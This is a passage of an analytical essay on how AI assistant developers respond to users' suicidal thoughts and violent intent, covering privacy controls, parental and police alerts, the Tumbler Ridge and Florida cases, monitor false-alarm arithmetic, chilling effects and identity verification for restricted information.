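In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Many told the chatbot things they would not tell another person. One said it offered "a feeling of complete lack of judgment or recourse for my honest thought". Others didn't want to burden friends who had problems of their own.

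Experiments with virtual interviewers suggest that people are more open when they believe no human is listening. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, tried less hard to look good and showed more sadness.

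Software may also help people answer honestly when the answer could have consequences. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas et al., 2017) describes a small group of American soldiers back from Afghanistan who reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form. They also reported more to the interviewer than on an anonymous version of the form, so fear for their military records doesn't fully explain the difference. A larger follow-up found a similar effect that fell just short of statistical significance. None of these participants thought the interviewer would call their family, so the results may not apply to an assistant that sends alerts.

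People can feel that their conversations with a chatbot are more private than they are. Vecchione and colleagues note that these conversations lack the legal protection of conversations with a clinician, and that a court can demand them. A user who learns this may stop confiding in the assistant. If so, better privacy would help keep users safe, as well as being good in itself.

Kwesi and colleagues tested which privacy controls might encourage people to talk. They asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support to imagine a chatbot with a particular control and rate how that control would change their willingness to use the chatbot. The researchers compared the ratings for each control with those for the option to delete a conversation.

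| Control | Odds of a higher willingness rating, compared with deleting a conversation |
|---|---|
| Delete the account and all data | about the same |
| Anonymous chat that the account doesn't save | about the same |
| Use without logging in | 54% lower |
| Turn memory off | 60% lower |
| Extra identity check at login | 60% lower |
| Refuse use of chats for training | 69% lower |
| Process chats on the user's own device | 75% lower |

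Processing chats on the user's own device would keep them from the company, but this option ranked last among the controls. Many participants didn't understand it, and some who understood it expected a less capable chatbot. Deletion was familiar, and 46 percent of those who rated it had already used it for sensitive conversations. But about 17 percent of all participants doubted that any control could really protect them. One participant worried that too much honesty about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house".

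These were reactions to imaginary chatbots, and people in distress may act differently. The controls lower in the table appealed less than deletion, but the comparison doesn't show that they would put people off. Still, the results suggest that offering deletion may encourage people to talk about suicidal thoughts, but deletion can also remove the history that would help an assistant recognise a later crisis.

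### What alerts could cost

If an assistant tells someone else about a user's suicidal thoughts, that person may be able to help in ways that software can't. But users who know about the alerts may decide to say nothing. The share of people at risk whom a monitor finds is

share who write about it × share of those whom the monitor recognises.

Suppose that 100 users have suicidal thoughts, 50 write about them, and the monitor identifies 90 percent of those 50, or 45 people. If the developer then introduces alerts and 10 of the 50 stop writing about their suicidal thoughts, the monitor identifies only 36 people, and even a perfect monitor would identify only 40.

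The alerts could still do more good overall if they helped each of those 36 people at least 25 percent more than the assistant's own reply had helped each of the original 45. But the 10 who fell silent would also lose any comfort they had got from talking. These numbers are invented. The real number of people whom alerts silence is hard to measure, because in the chats they look the same as people with nothing to disclose.

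The survey of young Australians suggests that the effect could be large. About two-thirds of participants said they would be more likely to tell a professional about suicidal thoughts if they knew it would stay confidential, which was the most popular of the six reasons offered. But participants were predicting their own behaviour, and a promise of complete confidentiality would stop a clinician from acting even when a patient was in immediate danger.

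### Asking directly

An assistant that suspects a user is having suicidal thoughts can ask, gently and without demanding an answer. In the same survey, 54 percent said they would be more likely to tell a professional who asked. McGillivray and colleagues cite research showing that asking does not cause harm or increase the risk of suicide. This evidence is about questions asked by people, and an assistant may need different wording or timing.

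Asking users whether they are having suicidal thoughts is less intrusive than secretly predicting it, because they know what the assistant is checking for and can decline to answer. Asking works less well if the assistant treats declining as a sign of danger, because users who want to be left alone will then answer "no" instead.

Asking about suicide isn't enough on its own, as the hospital in Chicago shows. Its staff asked every patient, but many of those who later took back their answer had received no help after giving it. An assistant that asks and then gives a stock message, or ends the conversation, could also teach users that disclosing suicidal thoughts doesn't bring help. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off someone in crisis may itself do harm.

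Users also need to know what will happen if they say "yes". McGillivray and colleagues recommend that clinicians explain the limits of confidentiality early, which may relieve unrealistic fears. An assistant could tell users who might learn of their answer and under what circumstances. This might deter some users, but in the experiment on data leaks, people shared more when they knew the exact risk than when it was vague.

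Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that assistants could act like members of the public who learn to recognise when someone is suicidal, ask them about it and guide them to help. An assistant in this role would only have to notice possible distress and make the next step towards help easier, without estimating anyone's chance of dying.

### Who should be told

A developer can respond to signs of suicidal thoughts in several ways, which differ in what it has to infer and who finds out.

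| Response | What the service has to know | Who finds out | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis information | Nothing, if every user can see it | Nobody else | An unnecessary message |
| Message to a chosen contact | That the user may be in serious danger, and whom they chose | Someone the user trusts | Embarrassment and loss of trust |
| Alert to a parent | That the user may be in serious danger, and who their parent is | A parent, whether or not the teenager would have told them | A family conflict or the loss of a private place to talk |
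| Emergency call | That the danger is immediate, and where the user is | Police or medical staff | An unwanted visit, and possibly a forced hospital stay |

Providing crisis information is the least intrusive option. In the United States, for example, an assistant can tell users that they can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. If this information is always easy to find, it can also reach people who never mention suicide. But users have to contact the helpline themselves, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Stamatis and colleagues measured whether Ash provided crisis information, not whether anyone used it or felt better.

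A chosen contact is someone the user names in advance, whom the service may tell if the user seems to be in serious danger. Users can pick someone likely to react well, and they agree to the arrangement before a crisis. The American survey suggests many would choose a partner or friend. However, the Dutch survey found that people who kept suicidal thoughts to themselves tended to have fewer social contacts, so those who most need this option may have nobody to name. A partner can also become a threat, so users need a way to change their contact privately.

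A parental alert gives teenagers less control. When OpenAI introduced these alerts for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that a small team of trained people would review signs of acute distress before contacting a parent. A reviewer can prevent some false alarms, but is also one more person who reads the teenager's private messages. Some parents will respond well, but in the American survey, people who had told a parent rated how helpful it was at 3.5 out of 5 on average, the lowest rating for any source. Ratings for parents also varied the most. Those participants had chosen to tell their parents, whereas an alert also reaches parents whom a teenager had deliberately not told.

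In 2026 tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT's alerts reached parents only after weeks of sensitive conversations, though OpenAI disputed the findings. If the alerts need that much evidence, they will produce fewer false alarms but miss a teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts only once. They also depend on ChatGPT knowing that the user is a teenager.

Emergency calls are the most intrusive response, and false alarms make them hard to justify unless danger seems immediate. In the random sample of 600 Ash conversations, the model that searched for risk flagged 11, and clinicians agreed with 6 of those flags. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 8,000 false alarms. Sending police to that many homes could do far more harm than showing people a helpline number they don't need. The correct flags also included conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent,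 so many of those users would not have needed an emergency visit.

An emergency call also requires an address, which a service may not have if it lets people chat anonymously. Collecting every user's location in advance would take away the anonymity that makes some people willing to talk. A developer could instead ask for a location only when a user seems to be in immediate danger, and explain why. Some users would refuse, and the assistant would have to keep talking with them and encourage them to contact someone who could be there in person.

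## Violent or criminal intent hidden from safety monitoring

Someone who plans to hurt other people has a reason to hide it from an assistant, because the developer may ban the account or call the police. But most people who write to an assistant about violence aren't planning any, and may be angry, writing a thriller or trying to understand the news. In 2025 and 2026, two developers read conversations that worried them, but only one decided to tell the police.

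### Two conversations that reviewers read

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged a ChatGPT account for possible links to violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

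O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers had considered whether to report the account. They had found no "credible and imminent planning", the high threshold OpenAI used at the time. According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI said it avoids over-enforcement partly because a visit from the police can be distressing. OpenAI discovered the killer's second account only after her name became public.

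In the other case, in Florida, a woman allegedly told Anthropic's assistant, Claude, on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and that a review team read them and reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she faces a felony charge of making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

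Software flagged both users, and people then read what they had written, so the outcome depended on where each company set its threshold for calling the police. The Florida messages named a target and mentioned a weapon, which made the decision easier. After the arrest, nobody can know whether the report prevented an attack. A developer that decides not to report someone discovers a mistake only if the person commits violence and the developer connects them to an account. Developers therefore have few reliable outcomes to help them set the threshold.

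### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users months before the letter. It could now report a user even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and under the new criteria it would have reported the June 2025 account. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Canada's AI minister said in March that OpenAI would recheck older cases too, but the company did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). In April, Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

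OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that month, describes the process in more detail. Software looks for warning signs, and trained staff read what it flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They refer the most serious cases for further investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

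OpenAI announced further changes in October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Teenagers will lose access to practical details about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. These measures affect many people who have no plan to hurt anyone, though they do not involve reporting users to anyone outside the company.

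Anthropic could report the Florida user under its existing privacy policy, in force since September 10, which allowed it to share personal data with the police to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

Legal pressure on OpenAI comes mainly from the case it didn't report. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to a news report that the law firm Edelson republished. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia intends to join the litigation. But someone whom a company wrongly reports may never find out, and so can't sue. A developer that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore report too many people.

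### Why a stated purpose carries little information

Asking users why they want dangerous information would rarely help an assistant, because someone planning a crime can claim to be writing a novel just as easily as someone who is writing one. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the amount a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

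Suppose the right amount of technical detail for each user lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the user knows it. The assistant wants to give the right amount, but every user wants 0.1 more. If the assistant believed precise claims, everyone would exaggerate. The most informative arrangement that gives nobody a reason to lie has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The assistant responds with the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user whose right amount is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so users below 0.3 prefer the lower response and users above it prefer the higher one. If users wanted at least 0.25 more than the right amount, no message would be credible and the assistant would give everyone 0.5.

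The conflict is greater when a user plans violence, because that user wants the assistant to treat them exactly like a harmless user. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question and 10 of them intend harm. If all 10,000 say it is for a novel, the assistant still knows only that 0.1 percent of them intend harm.

Giving a reason for a request can be weak evidence that the user intends harm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users intend harm and 9 of them give a reason, while only 30 percent of the other users do. About 3,000 people then give a reason, and 0.3 percent of them intend harm, which is three times the original rate. But an assistant that became suspicious of explanations would penalise about 3,000 honest people because of nine others, who could avoid suspicion by no longer explaining themselves.

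An admission is more informative than an excuse, because a person who says they plan to attack someone usually gains nothing by it. It still isn't proof, since people also write such things in anger, as jokes and in fiction. Admissions are the best evidence, but acting on them makes them rarer, because people admit less once they know it could lead to an arrest.

As with stories about suicide, an assistant can leave dangerous details out of every answer without judging which users are honest. OpenAI says it aims to do this when ChatGPT discusses violence for historical or educational purposes, but this also withholds the details from people with a legitimate need for them. OpenAI also looks for warning signs across a user's conversations, because a pattern may reveal a danger that no single message shows. Such patterns are probably harder to fake than a stated purpose, but also more intrusive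 to collect.

### Ten people in a million

Even a very accurate monitor mostly flags harmless people, because so few users plan violence. If ten out of a million users do, a monitor that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else will flag eight people who plan violence and about 1,000 who don't. If users then learn that they can be reported to the police, and half of those eight stop writing anything the monitor would notice, it will flag only four of the ten.

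| | Before users know about police reports | Half of the eight fall silent | Half of the harmless people it would flag fall silent too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning violence and flagged | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless but flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Planning violence and missed | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In the last column, the share of flags that are correct is back at its original level, so a developer watching only that figure would see no problem. But the monitor now misses six of the ten people planning violence, and 500 harmless people have stopped writing about things that mattered to them.

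As with alerts about suicidal thoughts, finding fewer people could still do more good overall. Reporting four people to the police is better than banning all eight if a report is more than twice as likely as a ban to stop an attack. In Tumbler Ridge, the ban did not stop the attack. But nobody knows how often police reports stop attacks, or whether close to half of people would fall silent.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false flags. Suppose they recognise 90 percent of the people planning violence and mistakenly report 2 percent of the harmless ones. They would make about 27 reports, 7 of them correct, before anyone falls silent, and about 24 reports, about 4 of them correct, after half of the eight fall silent. Reviewers would have to read over a thousand people's conversations. At the same rates, a service with a billion users would give them about a million people to check. Pulitzer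 Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former member of an OpenAI team who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. The team was tiny and could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

OpenAI made over 200 reports to the police between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is at most about one report for every five million weekly users. The company gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo points out, so the figure can't show whether reports have become more common. Judging the reports' accuracy would require knowing how many people the software flagged and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

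### What companies disclose about police reports

Users can't easily find out what would lead a company to report them. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They considered only cases where a company reports private conversations on its own initiative, not in response to a warrant or other official request.

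The study starts from *contextual integrity*, the theory that whether it's appropriate to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. Since norms for chatbots aren't yet settled, Cheon and colleagues borrowed from the rules for medical confidentiality and private messages, which allow disclosure to prevent serious harm. From these they developed eight criteria, some of which they consider essential, while others allow narrow exceptions or only give users more protection.

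| Criterion | Status | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited reports to this |
| Danger about to happen | Expected, with narrow exceptions | Only OpenAI limited reports to this |
| Identifiable target | Expected, with narrow exceptions | No company required it |
| A person decides, based on facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts count | Required | Only OpenAI said that people decide, and no company listed the decisive facts |
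| Police hear only about risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI said this |
| The company passes on only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft mentioned a limit |
| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, since it is up to the state |
| The company publishes its criteria and procedure, and tells the user afterwards | Publishing required, telling the user recommended | Only OpenAI described the whole procedure, and no company promised to tell the user |

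OpenAI does best in the table only if its safety notices override its privacy policy, which also lets it share data with governments for broader purposes, such as protecting its property. No company said which of its documents takes precedence. If the broader documents do, no company limits its reports to serious or imminent danger.

The three evaluators, who all helped write the study, agreed on 41 of 48 judgements. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but someone with different values might choose other criteria. Companies may also act differently from what their public documents describe. Anthropic's documents do not mention human review before a report, but the Florida investigators said a review team had read the messages.

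Cheon and colleagues argue that reporting someone to prevent an attack and prosecuting them for the words themselves need separate justifications. Florida's law on written threats, as McArthur (2022) quotes it, covers a message sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary may not intend anyone to read the message, but the company's staff can. A court would have to decide whether the law covers such a message. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review these cases before the state uses a conversation to punish its author, but they would still let the police act at once to prevent an attack.

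### For and against a duty to warn

US law generally allows companies to report emergencies to the police but doesn't require them to. One model for a legal duty is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Cheon and colleagues cite Lior's 2026 proposal to place a similar but narrow duty on AI companies.

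Supporters of a legal duty can point out that the developer may be the only one who knows about a plan, and that the intended victims have no way to protect themselves. A ban leaves the person free to continue elsewhere. A legal duty could also replace the companies' private criteria with public ones that courts can review. Canada's broader Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, though much depends on details still to be settled, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

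But an AI company knows much less than a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask follow-up questions. The company has text from a stranger and a monitor whose flags are mostly wrong. Fear of liability could lead it to report anything doubtful. American platforms are already required by law to report child sexual abuse material they find. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grossman and others, which found that these reports had quality problems and that police were overloaded. The law professor Michael Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should disclose more about their practices instead of reporting more users.

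A duty to warn could also fail to prevent violence if it stops people from talking. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in 2014 by comparing homicide rates in American states that adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* rule at different times. Edwards estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5 percent, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The effect seems large, given how few killers are likely to be in therapy, and the states may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason for caution about a broad legal duty, though it is a weaker argument against voluntary reports in cases like the one in Florida, where the user named a target and said she had a gun.

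Cheon and colleagues recommend reporting only imminent threats to an identifiable target, with a narrow exception for someone who is clearly preparing an attack but hasn't mentioned a date or place. If a user writes "I want to kill them" in anger, with no sign of a weapon or a plan, they think the company should suggest counselling and tell nobody. If a user writes that they bought a gun for an attack, a reviewer could report it after confirming from the rest of the conversation that the user intends to carry out the attack and is realistically able to. This exception might have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, depending on what its owner wrote.

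### Whether people say less when the police might find out

People sometimes avoid lawful behaviour for fear of attracting official attention, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 study by Jonathon Penney, which tracked visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism and related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US government monitored the internet. Visits had been rising, but they dropped immediately after the revelations and then kept declining.

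The timing fits a chilling effect, but Penney could not randomly choose which readers heard about the surveillance. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and a burst of visits before June 2013 could make ordinary traffic afterwards look like a decline. Comparing sensitive subjects with others helps with this problem. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker did this with Google data and also found fewer searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In a 2017 survey by Penney, most respondents said government monitoring would make them more careful about what they searched for, though people don't always do what they predict.

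None of these studies involved chatbots, and Cheon and colleagues describe the evidence as an analogy. The effect could be larger for a chatbot, because a conversation reveals more about someone than a visit to an article. It could also be smaller, because people get personal help in return and may not know that anyone else can read what they write. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police. Those users may not have changed what they wrote to the chatbot, though.

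Researchers could test the effect on ordinary users by telling a randomly chosen half of participants about a chatbot's policy on police reports, asking everyone to talk to it about a time they were furious with someone, and comparing how much the two groups disclosed. This would not measure the effect on people planning violence. If ten in a million users are planning it, a study of 10,000 people would be unlikely to include any of them. The share of dangerous people who fall silent, which has such a large effect in the million-user example, may therefore remain unknown.

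Clearer reporting rules might reduce the harm to users who pose no threat. Users can be open about an angry thought if they know that a company reports only concrete plans, but they have to guess if they know only that it may share data "to protect safety". Cheon and colleagues therefore want companies to publish which facts lead to a report, such as a target or a weapon, but not how the detection software works. People planning violence could also learn from these criteria what not to mention. But they already have a strong reason to keep quiet, so the information may help them less than it helps everyone else.

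### Checking who is asking

For some dangerous subjects, a developer can require evidence that is harder to fake than a user's own claim. A security specialist may need to study an attack to stop it, and a biologist may need details about a disease that most users don't. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a special access programme for life scientists that gave approved institutions more detailed answers on subjects with both helpful and harmful uses, but not help with making weapons. In February 2026, it introduced a cybersecurity programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a whole team.

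To illustrate what such a programme can achieve, suppose that 1,000 people ask for restricted security information, of whom 990 have a legitimate purpose and 10 intend harm. Suppose also that 30 percent of the legitimate users, and one of the ten who intend harm, can prove that they work in the field.

| | Legitimate purpose | Intend harm | Share who intend harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 990 | 10 | 1.0% |
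| Verified | 297 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Not verified | 693 | 9 | 1.3% |

Verification cuts the risk among approved users by two-thirds, but it shuts out 693 people with a legitimate purpose. They might include students, hobbyists, independent researchers and people whose employers or identity documents the developer doesn't recognise. A journalist or activist who needs to stay anonymous might qualify but refuse to apply.

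The programme also affects legitimate users who don't verify themselves. If 90 percent of legitimate users verified, the unverified group would contain the other 99 and the nine who intend harm, raising the share who intend harm to 8 percent. A developer might then treat unverified users with more suspicion, even though their behaviour had not changed. Customers who didn't disclose what they would pay faced the same problem when others provided proof.

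Developers can check a person's identity and job but not their intentions. One of the ten people in the example was a dishonest specialist who passed because their credentials were real. Verification still makes misuse riskier for the user, since the developer knows who is responsible and can hold the employer to account. It is also intrusive because it attaches a name to a record of sensitive questions. The safeguards for age checks, such as using an outside company, would help with this.

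This approach works best when a user's legitimate need comes from a job that someone can confirm. It does little for a person frightened by their own violent thoughts, who has no credential to show and might stop talking if the assistant asked for one.
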